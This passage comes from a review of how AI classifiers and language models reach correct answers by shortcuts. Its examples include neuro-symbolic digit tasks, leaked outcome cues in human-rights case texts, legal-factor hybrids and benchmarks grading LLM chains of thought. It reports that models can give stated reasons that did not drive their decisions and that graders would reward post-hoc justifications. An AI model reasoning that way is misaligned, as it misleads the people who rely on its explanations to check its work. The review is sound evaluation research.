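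| Prototypes | One labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Reconstruction requires the model to redraw the input from its concepts. In the example with two sums, this would remove the shortcut, because the network labels both 0 and 2 as 1, and that label does not determine which digit to draw. But reconstruction does not prevent a swap, since a model that always labels 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 can still redraw both. It also requires a second network to do the drawing, and street scenes are very hard to redraw. Marconato and colleagues list reconstruction as having prevented all shortcuts on digit addition, which is hard to reconcile with scores of 0.01 to 0.07 on this variant of the task.

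The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts and penalize the network during training when it gets them wrong, but labels cost money. In the worst case, a very flexible network could fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still misidentify the rest, so the developer would have to label every combination. A vision-language model could supply the labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which such models got even basic visual concepts wrong.

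Prototypes make better use of a few labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the prototype for a concept is the average of the lists for its labelled examples. The probability of a concept then depends on how close a new image is to that concept's prototype:

P(c | x) = exp(−d(c)²) / Σ exp(−d(c′)²)

Here d(c) is the distance from image x to the prototype of concept c, and the sum runs over all the competing concepts c′. When the rules push the network to change its label for an unlabelled image, the size of the change also depends on which prototypes the image already resembles. A 2 that looks like the labelled 2 is therefore hard to reclassify as a 1, even if that would make the digits add up correctly.

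The ten labelled images were not enough on their own. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also pretrained ordinary versions of the three models on these images and more than 150 altered copies, but the models scored only 0.39 to 0.55. In a task with coloured geometric shapes, however, DeepProbLog's score rose from 0.25 to 0.91 with similar pretraining and to 0.94 with prototypes, so most of the gain came from the labels themselves. The prototype score in that task fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

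On BDD-OIA, the results were much weaker. The researchers labelled 126 images with 21 yes-or-no concepts each, for a total of 2,646 labels. DeepProbLog's score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.15. The model treated fewer different combinations of concepts as the same, but it still recognised most of them badly. Prototypes work best when the network represents images of the same concept similarly, which is more likely for a handwritten 3 than for a pedestrian in a busy street.

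### Adding rules and tasks

Experts can sometimes remove a shortcut by adding a rule. In the driving example, they could state that a red light and a green light never appear together. If the network recognises the green light in a photograph of someone crossing, it can no longer report a red light, so it has to report a pedestrian. This requires no new labels, but an expert has to see which concepts the existing rules leave undetermined. It also isn't always possible, because a new rule can change the task itself, as any rule added to addition would.

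Training one network on several tasks that share concepts has a similar effect, because its concepts then have to satisfy all the rules at once. In the example with two sums, training on the products as well would be enough. Both correct products are 0, but the shortcut treats 0 and 2 as 1 and 1, which gives a product of 1. This approach requires a second set of labels, and the choice of task matters.

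Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with the training sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If the network must also identify the larger digit, it can still get every answer right with a shortcut, reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6. They recommend asking for the product instead of the larger digit, and mistakenly state that only the intended reading then fits. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both sums and both products right, because neither operation depends on the order of the digits. Asking for the sum, the product and the larger digit would leave only the intended reading.

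The way a model connects its rules to its network can also affect whether it learns shortcuts. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints in a single matrix and conclude that such design choices play a critical role in reducing shortcuts. But if a shortcut always reports the same wrong concepts for the same true ones and gets every label right, any design that applies the same rules allows it, unless the network itself cannot learn it.

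### Models that know what they don't know

Uncertainty-aware models leave the shortcuts in place and warn the user about them. Ideally, such a model would have high confidence when identifying green lights, which it can learn from the labels, and low confidence when distinguishing red lights from pedestrians.

Most neuro-symbolic models can't express this uncertainty because they treat concepts as independent. Suppose a network is trained to detect whether two bits differ, and its input is a 1 followed by a 0. The labels can't distinguish the correct reading (1, 0) from the swapped one (0, 1), so a model that reflected this ambiguity would give each a probability of 0.5. A model with independent concepts can only give each bit a 50% chance of being 1, which puts half the total probability on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and these lead to the wrong label. Training penalises this, so the model becomes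 confident in one reading, whether or not it is the right one.

A method called bears avoids the problem by training several concept networks and rewarding them for disagreeing about the concepts while they all get the labels right. The networks have to agree on any concept that the labels determine, and their average is uncertain about the rest. Five to ten networks were enough in experiments, but training them takes correspondingly more computation. A newer method, NeSyDM, needs only one network, which fills in the concepts step by step so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. According to Marconato and colleagues, it matches or improves on bears in recognising concepts in new kinds of data and in how well its confidence reflects its accuracy.

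Neither method requires concept labels, but both can reduce the number a developer has to buy. An expert can label the concepts the model is least certain about, instead of labelling images at random.

### When the model learns the final step too

Concept bottleneck models can learn the wrong concepts and the wrong rule for combining them at the same time. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that has to learn whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training data contain every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtract the second reading from the first. This gives the right answer, 0 or 1, for all the training pairs, but it gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

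There are usually far more such joint shortcuts than ordinary ones, and remedies that work when the rules are fixed are less effective against them. Even correct concepts do not guarantee a correct final step. Training a concept bottleneck model on Bench-Capon's type A claims, with perfect labels for all six conditions, would do little to make it give each condition its proper weight. Fixing the final step avoids that problem. Some legal systems do this by learning to recognise factors and applying expert rules to them, but a sound decision then depends on recognising the factors correctly.

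## What can be checked when cases are real texts and experts disagree?

The networks that learned Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights from generated cases received 32 yes-or-no factors, and a known rule determined every verdict. A model's reasons are harder to check on real cases. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated someone's rights under the Convention, and its judgments describe the events in a few thousand words. Nobody has marked the factors in most of these texts, and there is no complete rule to compare a model with.

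Researchers usually train a classifier on the facts section of each judgment to predict whether the court found a violation. Court staff write that section and finalise it only after the court has decided, so its wording can reflect the outcome.

### Words that give away the outcome

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found such traces in a dataset of about 11,000 cases. In the training data, the word "represented" appeared in 68% of the cases labelled as non-violations but only 17% of the violations, because of how the court's documents are laid out. About 2,600 of the 3,549 "non-violations" were inadmissible cases, which the court had rejected on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline. In those documents, the facts section opens with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer.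 In admissible cases, this information comes in an earlier section, which the dataset left out. Because that section was missing, the first paragraph number also differed, averaging 6.1 in violation cases and 1.8 in the others.

Given these percentages, the rule "no violation if the text contains 'represented'" would be right in about 75% of the training cases. The neural models had picked up both cues. When Santosh and colleagues inserted "represented" into the facts of a violation case, the models' answer flipped. When they removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the ordinary model's F1 score fell from 81.2 to 51.2 out of 100, which is close to guessing.

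To find more distracting words, they trained small decision trees to predict the outcome from single words. They listed every word that a tree used, removed those words, and trained new trees. A specialist on the court sorted the list into words that could play a part in legal reasoning and words that could not. For the question of whether there was any violation, she rejected "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Sorting the list took far less of her time than annotating thousands of cases would have.

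Adversarial training then suppressed the distractors. One part of the model turns the text into a list of numbers, and another part predicts the outcome from them. Santosh and colleagues added small networks that try to guess from the same numbers which distracting words occurred, which state was accused and how long the text was. The first part of the model learns to minimise

L(outcome) − Σ λₖ · L(distractorₖ)

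Here L is the prediction error and λₖ sets the weight of distractor k. The model lowers the total by predicting the outcome well while making the distractors hard to guess.

To test whether the model's focus had improved, the researchers used two sets of 50 cases in which experts had marked the relevant paragraphs. They used Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, to rank each case's paragraphs by their influence on the model's prediction. If an expert marked eight paragraphs in a case, the score is the share of the top eight ranked paragraphs that the expert had also marked.

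| Question | Match, random paragraphs | Match, ordinary model | Match, corrected model | F1, ordinary | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there any violation? | 28.2% | 29.7% | 34.5% | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Which articles did the applicant invoke? | 36.7% | 39.1% | 44.8% | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| Which articles did the state violate? | 36.7% | 40.1% | 46.0% | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| The same, given the articles invoked | 36.7% | 41.4% | 44.9% | 68.2 | 69.3 |

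The ordinary model's focus was only 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points better than a random choice of paragraphs. The corrected model's focus was 6.3 to 9.3 points better than random, but the expert had not marked more than half of its top paragraphs. With so few cases, the standard errors are about three points. The correction hardly changed predictive performance.

The match also depends on an attribution method, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such methods can mislead. A more direct check would be to insert "represented" into the corrected model's cases and count how many predictions change. Another weakness is that the expert judged each word in isolation. On the question of which articles the state violated, she also rejected "hearing" and "detained", although a trial's fairness can depend on whether the hearing was public.

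### Better predictions, the same focus

Later studies still find low agreement between models and experts. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) compared the two word by word, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Giving the models the text of the relevant article raised their F1 scores from about 75 or 76 to 80 or 81, but their agreement with the experts' highlights stayed at about 0.12 for one expert and 0.09 to 0.10 for the other.

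Some of the labels were also wrong. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) rechecked the dataset in which "represented" had been a strong cue and found that only 1,143 of its 5,263 "non-violations" were real. Most of the rest were inadmissible cases, and some were violations that a keyword search had missed.

Namazov and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, trained a classifier that reached an F1 score of 77, and used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. A legal expert read the extracts from ten cases and judged whether they supported the finding of a violation and were sufficient for it. The extracts failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases with one method and in seven with the other, called MaRC. Yet MaRC had done well on the usual measures of faithfulness. When its extracts were the only input, they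 scored 0.61 for preserving the classifier's confidence, compared with 0.25 for random extracts (higher is better). Many of the extracts were fragments such as "stated that, based". Another expert, asked to pick out the important facts in the same cases, chose whole paragraphs or long passages.

### Letting expert rules derive the verdict

One response is a hybrid legal system in which a language model assigns factors to a case and an expert-built hierarchy derives the verdict from them. The idea predates current language models. According to *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024), Ashley and Brüninghaus proposed a program in 2009 that found factors in case texts and predicted outcomes from them, whereas earlier systems needed people to enter the factors by hand.

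Bench-Capon, whose 1993 experiment started this line of work, later developed a hybrid for Article 6 with Mumford and Atkinson. In *Reasoning with Legal Cases* (2022), they trained a separate language model for each item in the hierarchy. They tested the approach on a larger scale in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* (2023). The hierarchy has five issues at the top, 18 intermediate factors below them and 34 leaf factors below those.

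To get training labels, they paid 27 final-year law students to read the court's reasoning in 695 judgments. For each issue and intermediate factor, a student recorded whether it was satisfied, not satisfied or not relevant to the case. The language models saw only the facts. In the experiments, Mumford and colleagues merged the first two answers, so the models only had to predict whether a factor was relevant:

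| Level | Items | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | F1 for relevant items | Matthews coefficient (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 5 | 81.0% | 78.9% | 55.0 | 34.2 |
| Intermediate factors | 18 | 88.2% | 89.0% | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Leaf factors | 34 | 88.2% | 90.0% | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Most factors are irrelevant to most cases, so accuracy overstates how well the models did here, and the last two columns are more informative. The models had learned something, but their results varied widely and were worst on rare factors.

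The leaf scores are even harder to interpret because the students did not label leaf factors. Mumford and colleagues calculated those labels from the level above. For example, "access to court" has two leaf factors: whether the applicant had the opportunity to go before a tribunal, and whether there were legitimate reasons for limiting access. Both receive the same label weights in every case, so a model could not learn from these labels to recognize cases where only one applies.

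These figures don't cover the verdict, which also depends on whether each relevant factor was satisfied. Collenette and colleagues' version of the hierarchy nearly always reached the court's verdict when people entered the facts by hand, so errors are more likely to come from the language models than from the hierarchy. If each of the five issues had an 81% chance of being judged correctly, independently of the others, all five would be right in only about 35% of cases. The verdict can still be correct despite some of these errors, because a single failed issue is enough for a violation.

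A lawyer can follow such a system from "no access to court" to "unfair" to "violation" and dispute any step, but still cannot see why the language model labelled the applicant as having no access to court. It might have relied on the name of the accused state or a stock phrase. Because the models learn from labelled factors, they are less likely than a model with a reasoning shortcut to swap two concepts unnoticed, but each may still use a shortcut for its own factor. The reasons behind each factor therefore still need checking, but they are easier to check than the reasons behind a verdict, because a lawyer can more readily say which facts bear on access to an interpreter than which bear on the whole verdict.

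Newer language models contain information about legal factors, but it is unclear how well that information captures the factors' meaning. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, studied 26 factors from American trade secret law in three small models. They used short passages written by a language model, each built around one factor. A simple classifier identified every factor almost perfectly from a model's internal values. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs did almost as well, so the result does not show whether the models represent the factor itself or only its usual wording.

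A harder test would check whether a feature can distinguish two closely related factors. One factor applies if a competitor could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart (reverse engineering), and the other if the defendant did so. Zhang and Ashley also searched for the single internal feature that best identified each factor. In the smallest model, the selected feature has the same number for both, so it is probably the same feature. This barely affects the scores, because passages about the first factor make up only about 3.5% of the negative examples for the second. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, a feature that could not tell the two apart at all could still rank positive passages above negative ones 98% of the time. Only a test set dedicated to passages about these two factors would expose the confusion.

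### How far the experts agree

The checks described so far use the expert's view as the standard, but experts can disagree. Xu and colleagues asked two specialists in human rights law to predict the outcome of 40 cases and highlight the words that mattered, separately for each article the applicant had invoked. Across the resulting 76 pairs of annotations, agreement between the specialists, measured by kappa, averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56.

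Part of the disagreement came from a vague task. Article 6 covers many separate rights, and the experts did not know which of them the applicant had invoked. Their agreement averaged 0.15 on Article 6 and 0.26 on other articles. It was 0.09 for secondary complaints that the court's database had left out. More precise instructions might help, but they would not remove the disagreement that comes from the Convention's abstract wording, which often allows several justifications for the same outcome.

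The models' agreement with each expert was roughly 0.1, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.24, about twice as high. Even a model that behaved exactly like one expert would score poorly against the other, so low agreement with a single expert's highlights is weak evidence of unsound reasons. High agreement would not prove much either because, as Xu and colleagues point out, two people can highlight the same words for different reasons.

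Mumford and colleagues' law students agreed about factors much more than the two specialists agreed about highlighted words, with the students reaching a kappa of 0.55 for violations and 0.57 for non-violations. The students answered questions about named factors and could read the court's reasoning, whereas the specialists had only the facts. The studies used different versions of kappa, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a list of factors is a more consistent standard than highlighted words.

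The facts section of a case may not contain enough information for anyone to predict the verdict. In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) asked 41 students to decide Article 6 cases from that section. The students were right 51% of the time, whereas always answering "violation" would have been right 60% of the time. Law students who had studied the Convention or worked on its cases did no better (48%). Experienced human rights lawyers might have done better, but the result is a reason to be suspicious of a classifier that does well on such texts. It may have found legal patterns that the students missed, or it may be using traces of the outcome in the text.

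### When the correct verdict is uncertain

The verdicts in the training data can be as debatable as the annotations. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) introduced the term label indeterminacy for data in which some correct labels are unknowable and every way of estimating them requires an unverifiable assumption. For example, if doctors withdraw life support from a patient, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered.

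Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, applied the idea to the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges decides most cases. A few go on to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which is the final authority and sometimes disagrees with the Chamber. Steging and Zbiegień treated the Grand Chamber's view as the correct label, which makes it unknown for the 5,902 Article 6 cases in their data that only a Chamber decided. They trained models with nine ways of handling those cases. Four of them give an idea of the differences (Matthews coefficients × 100, averaged over seven training sets):

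| Treatment of Chamber cases in training | 34 Grand Chamber test cases | 871 Chamber test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's verdict | −4.7 | 14.4 |
| Leave them out | 18.7 | 0.1 |
| Label as a violation if any judge voted for one | 1.4 | 11.6 |
| Keep only unanimous decisions | 1.3 | 15.2 |

For one Chamber case, the models predicted an average violation probability of 0.93 when trained on data where a single judge's vote was enough for a violation label, and 0.02 when trained only on unanimous Chamber decisions. Steging and Zbiegień found nothing unusual about the case that would explain the difference. The models performed poorly, and their Grand Chamber scores varied greatly between training sets, so better models might disagree less. Every case has a definite label if the goal is only to know what the Chamber decided, but a developer who wants to know what the law requires must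 choose among labels, and that choice can determine which reasons the model learns.

Changes in the law cause a related problem. Suppose Parliament had raised the pension age for women from 60 to 65 halfway through the period covered by the welfare agency's files. The agency would have granted the benefit to a woman of 62 before the change and refused it on identical facts afterwards. A classifier that did not know the date could not get both claims right, however sound its reasoning. Mumford and colleagues dealt with this by using only cases from 2015 onwards, because their hierarchy describes the law from that year. An expert can update one factor in such a hierarchy and leave the rest alone, whereas a trained network needs new cases.

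The specialists' annotations may also reflect what matters in law now rather than what mattered to the judges at the time. Xu and colleagues found that the two specialists agreed more about cases that had divided the judges (0.34) than about unanimous ones (0.22). They suggest that this is because the law had since settled the disputed points.

### Must an explanation match human knowledge?

Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, reject human agreement as a test of explanations. They work on models like Plyler and Chi's, in which one network selects a small part of the input and a second predicts from that part alone. They argue that the selection should reveal what the model learned from its data, whether or not people would agree with it. In their example, a model predicts cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. A doctor would point to symptoms instead,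 but Dai and Goebel defend the hospital's name as an explanation because it truthfully reflects what the model learned and warns people that the prediction may be unreliable.

They are right about explanations, but the warning only works for someone who knows that a hospital's name is not a sign of cancer. Domain knowledge should not be used to judge whether the explanation is faithful, but it is needed to judge whether the model is sound. A tester can do both by first establishing what the model used, regardless of what an expert would like to see, and then asking the expert whether it was a valid reason.

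Namazov and colleagues print 25 of the fragments that the legal expert rejected, all from a single case, *Malayevy v. Russia*, and 14 contain a running paragraph number, as in "agreement . 7 . on". The fragments are worthless as legal reasons, but they could accurately show that the classifier relied on paragraph numbers, as the models in the 2022 study did. They could also be an accident of the extraction method. The expert's verdict cannot settle which explanation is right, but deleting the numbers and running the classifier again would.

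The aims diverge when researchers choose a score to optimise. Dai and Goebel propose measuring how accurately a model predicts when it may use only a small share of the input. This measure can show that a selection is informative, but not that it is legitimate. On film reviews, a model limited to about 10% of the words was right 91.2% of the time, compared with 91.4% for one that read everything. On the human rights data, however, the same measure would reward a model for selecting the word "represented", which is short and highly predictive.

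The design also does not reveal everything about the model's reasons. The second network uses only the selected words, but the first reads the whole text and could encode its own classification in its selection, for instance by selecting a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. Dai and Goebel acknowledge this possibility.

### Precedent in place of a rulebook

Where nobody has written down the rule, past decisions can serve as the domain knowledge. Lawyers argue a fortiori ("all the more so") when they say that a case at least as strong as a decided one should have the same outcome. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out two formal versions by the philosopher John Horty. Both start by dividing factors into those that favour the plaintiff and those that favour the defendant. In the simpler one, the result model, a past win for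 the plaintiff settles a new case if

P(new) ⊇ P(old) and D(new) ⊆ D(old)

P is the set of factors that favour the plaintiff, and D is the set that favour the defendant. The new case must have every factor in the old case that favoured the plaintiff, and no factor favouring the defendant that the old case lacked.

Take an invented trade secret dispute that the plaintiff won. The defendant had signed a confidentiality agreement, and the plaintiff had taken security measures. In the defendant's favour, the product could be reverse-engineered, and the plaintiff had revealed information during negotiations. Three new cases come up:

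| New case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Outcome under the result model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreement, security measures, defendant knew the information was confidential | Could be reverse-engineered | Plaintiff must win |
| 2 | Agreement | Could be reverse-engineered | Open |
| 3 | Agreement, security measures | Could be reverse-engineered, plaintiff told outsiders | Open |

Horty's reason model also records which factors the court relied on. If the court based its decision on the agreement alone, the agreement outweighed both of the defendant's factors, and the plaintiff must win case 2 as well. Case 3 remains open because telling outsiders is a factor that the court has not weighed.

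A classifier's user could search for a precedent that supports each prediction. If the classifier predicted a win for the plaintiff in case 1, the precedent would justify that prediction to a judge, but it would not show why the classifier made it. The same precedent would justify the same prediction made by a coin toss or by a model that relied on the plaintiff's nationality. The search can expose some wrong predictions, such as a win for the defendant in case 1, which would contradict the precedent, but it cannot check predictions in open cases.

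It also requires reliable decisions. One wrongly labelled precedent imposes the wrong outcome on every stronger case. In the older human rights dataset, 78% of the "non-violation" labels were wrong. When the law has changed, old and new precedents can require opposite outcomes for the same facts.

A tester can learn more about the model by editing precedents, much as ordinary texts are edited to make contrast sets. The tester could take cases that the plaintiff won and the model decided correctly, add a factor in the plaintiff's favour to each, and run the model again. If its answer switches to the defendant, the model is treating that factor, or the words that express it, the wrong way round. This test requires agreement only about which side the factor favours, not a complete rule. However, a model that ignores the factor would also pass, so the tester also needs pairs of decided cases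 whose outcomes differed because of that factor.

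## Do a language model's stated reasons show that it applied the rules?

Most classifiers discussed so far return only a class. A large language model can take the rules and the facts of a case as text, write out its reasoning step by step (its chain of thought), and then give a decision. An expert can check this reasoning against the rules condition by condition, which is much easier than extracting rules from a fine-tuned language model's internal variables.

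A language model generates its reasoning in the same way as its decision, and the reasoning may not be what led to the decision. A model could correctly assess all six conditions of the welfare benefit and still base its answer on something else in the prompt. An expert therefore has to check both whether the stated reasons are correct and whether they affected the decision.

### Grading the reasons as well as the answer

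In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) graded stated reasons on a large scale. They use "warrant" to mean the stated link from rules and evidence to a decision. In their opening example, two responses correctly reject a claim, so a test of accuracy alone would score them equally. One cites a missed deadline but overlooks a valid waiver. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because it is not covered.

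The benchmark has four tasks. Models answer questions about policies (for example, whether a buyer can reclaim VAT on a computer), test conditions against contracts, apply administrative regulations, and decide whether basketball transactions comply with the NBA's collective bargaining agreement. Six open-weight models answered 904 prompts 16 times each, for a total of 86,784 responses. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, listed the claims in each chain of thought without seeing the correct judgements. An ordinary program then compared the list with a reference. A warrant is complete only if it passes five checks:

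| Check | What the response has to do |
|---|---|
| Rule use | Base each judgement on the rules that govern it |
| Condition | State the correct judgement on every required condition, including exceptions |
| Evidence | Support each judgement with the facts supplied |
| Aggregation | Combine all the judgements as the rules prescribe |
| Outcome | Reach the right decision |

On average, 40.2% of correct answers had incomplete warrants:

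| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers with incomplete warrants | The same, without the aggregation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 76.7% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 48.8% | 46.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 36.7% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 28.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 24.8% | 17.5% |

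The two DeepSeek models raise the average, and the other four average 29%. The larger model did better in each family. The six models include none of the strongest from late 2026, whose gaps may be smaller.

About 36% of the incomplete warrants failed at least two of the first four checks. When Zhao and colleagues split each incomplete warrant equally among the checks it failed, rule use accounted for 36.4% of the failures, evidence for 25.2%, aggregation for 23.2% and condition for 15.2%. Placing the relevant passages in longer documents lowered the share of complete warrants by 6.7 percentage points on average. Adding a few misleading passages made almost no difference.

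Three legal professionals reviewed 720 of the responses and agreed with the automatic labels on 87% of them. Agreement was 98% for contracts but 79% for basketball transactions. The reviewers applied the benchmark's definition of completeness, so their agreement supports the labelling but doesn't show whether the definition is good.

### Stricter than a sufficient argument

A warrant can be incomplete even when its argument is valid. In one contract case, the model had to judge three conditions, and a single contradicted condition was enough for a negative answer. It judged all three correctly and based its negative answer on the contradicted one. That condition alone proves the answer, but the benchmark counts the warrant as incomplete because the final step leaves out the other two.

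By the same standard, an official who refuses the welfare benefit to a man of 34 would have to address the other five conditions as well as his age. The two standards require the same thing when a claim is granted, because a sufficient argument then has to establish all six conditions.

Without the aggregation check, the average falls from 40.2% to 35.7%. The lower figure must still include some sufficient arguments, because a response that stops at the first decisive condition still fails the condition check. So neither percentage is the share of correct answers that rest on a faulty argument.

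Nobody had asked the models for every condition, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether brevity explained the gap. They told the models to assess every condition and applicable rule, even those that could no longer affect the decision. The gap fell from 40.1% to 38.1% when the models answered in free prose, and to 38.8% when they filled in a form. So brevity explains little of the gap, unless the models ignored the instruction.

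Some of the faults are errors of reasoning. One regulation required a person to have had treatment and a likely discharge from the army because of a disability. The applicant's father had lost a leg in the army, but the facts mentioned neither treatment nor discharge. The model correctly answered that there was not enough evidence, but its reasoning included the sentence "He lost a leg, likely discharged." This unsupported guess did no harm because the missing information about treatment was enough to justify the answer. If the facts had mentioned treatment, the same guess could have led to a wrong decision.

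### Can another model find the gaps?

Reading thousands of chains of thought is slow, so an agency might want a second model to flag the incomplete ones. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 existing evaluators, of which 15 were language models with written instructions on what to check and three were models built to score responses. They measured each evaluator's success by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen complete warrant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting half. Suppose two complete warrants score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incomplete ones score 0.7 and 0.4. The complete warrant has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scores give 50%.

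When the test included only correct answers, the best evaluator scored only 57.26%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 70.54% with wrong answers included and 55.99% without them. A wrong answer has an incomplete warrant by definition, so an evaluator can do fairly well on the mixed test by identifying wrong answers. Three evaluators given the response about the lost leg estimated the probability that its warrant was complete at 0.90, 0.90 and 0.98.

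Zhao and colleagues then trained a scoring model on the warrant labels. It reached 69.24% among correct answers, compared with 58.87% for the same model trained on whether answers were correct. This is clearly better, but hardly enough for unsupervised use. At the chosen threshold, the model trained on warrant labels caught about a third of the incomplete warrants and wrongly flagged about 16% of the complete ones.

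All these scores rate what a response states. The evaluators were instructed to assess the expressed warrant and "not the model's unobserved internal reasoning," so a model that decided first and then wrote a flawless justification would get full marks.

### Puzzles about lying witnesses

Another way to test reasoning is with generated puzzles, because a program can create new ones with known answers and control their difficulty. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) does this with witness testimony. Each puzzle begins as an attack graph, a diagram whose arrows show which arguments attack which others. In the text version, each argument becomes a witness statement, and each attack becomes an accusation of lying. The model is told that "witnesses should be believed unless there is testimony that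 they are lying."

For example, Alice says that the train is late. Bob and Charlie each say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Nobody contradicts Dan, so Charlie's statement is rejected. But nobody contradicts Bob either, so Alice should not be believed and the answer is "no".

If the witnesses form a single chain, in which each accuses the one before, the rule is

believe the first witness ⇔ the number of witnesses is odd

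In a branching puzzle, several separate chains of accusers lead to the first witness, who should be believed only if every chain has an even number of members. Steging and colleagues made the puzzles harder by adding witnesses and chains and by shuffling the statements. They used all 508 possible structures with up to 15 witnesses, including single chains, and wrote five versions of each with different names and statements.

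They tested seven models available in January 2025. The scores are Matthews coefficients multiplied by 100:

| Model | Single chains | Branching puzzles | Branching, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.4 | 21.1 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o | 47.5 | 24.2 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.7 | 13.6 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.9 | 17.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.5 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.6 | 48.7 | 32.3 |
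| o1-preview | 100 (75 puzzles) | 56.7 (262 hard puzzles) | – |

Accuracy would have been a poor measure here because most of the right answers were "no". Always answering "no" would have been right on 91% of the branching set, more often than any of the first six models was. On the hard puzzles, o1-preview was 91.6% accurate, but the published figures imply that always answering "no" would have been right 95.4% of the time. They also imply that o1-preview made 22 mistakes, and that in all of them it answered "yes" when the right answer was "no".

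The written answers help to explain the scores. With just two witnesses, GPT-4o-mini did not believe the accuser because nothing supported the accusation, although the puzzle's rule requires no support. GPT-4o solved puzzles with two witnesses and did well on chains with an odd number, but it did badly on longer chains with an even number. Steging and colleagues suggest that it tended to accept the first statement it read, which gives the right answer on an odd chain for the wrong reason. In the example with Alice, GPT-4o followed the path from Dan through Charlie to Alice and left Bob out of its conclusion. When the same statements were given in reverse order, it answered correctly.

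Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on harder problems of the same kind, but included no Claude models and none of OpenAI's proprietary GPT models. It generated 1,440 problems in which rules, exceptions and preferences interact, mostly in symbolic notation, and used a program to check the answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4% of the problems completely, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 62.9% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0%.

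In the task closest to the witness puzzles, models must decide which claims stand once all the attacks are taken into account. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 89.7 out of 100 with partial credit, but got everything right in only 34.2% of the problems. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash had trouble explaining why a claim fails and which arguments defeat it, scoring 93.6 with partial credit but getting only 57.5% of the answers completely right. These problems are more complex than the witness puzzles, so the results don't show that current models would still fail the puzzles.

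Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding answers that passed the program's checks. On new problems, its score for changing a set of arguments to produce a required result rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, but its score for analysing arguments rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%.

### Correct answers with unintended rules

The witness puzzles give the rule in the question, but *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studies puzzles in which the solver has to discover it. Each of the 480 puzzles in its benchmark, ConceptARC, shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The designers built each puzzle around a simple idea, such as "inside and outside."

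Beger and colleagues asked three models for the new grid and the rule in words, then sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, which capture the designers' idea, unintended rules, which fit the examples in some other way, and incorrect rules, which do not fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the values that occurred least often, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer. The models received each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9 that stood for colours, so a program could sort colours by size, although that order had nothing to do with the puzzle.

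| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

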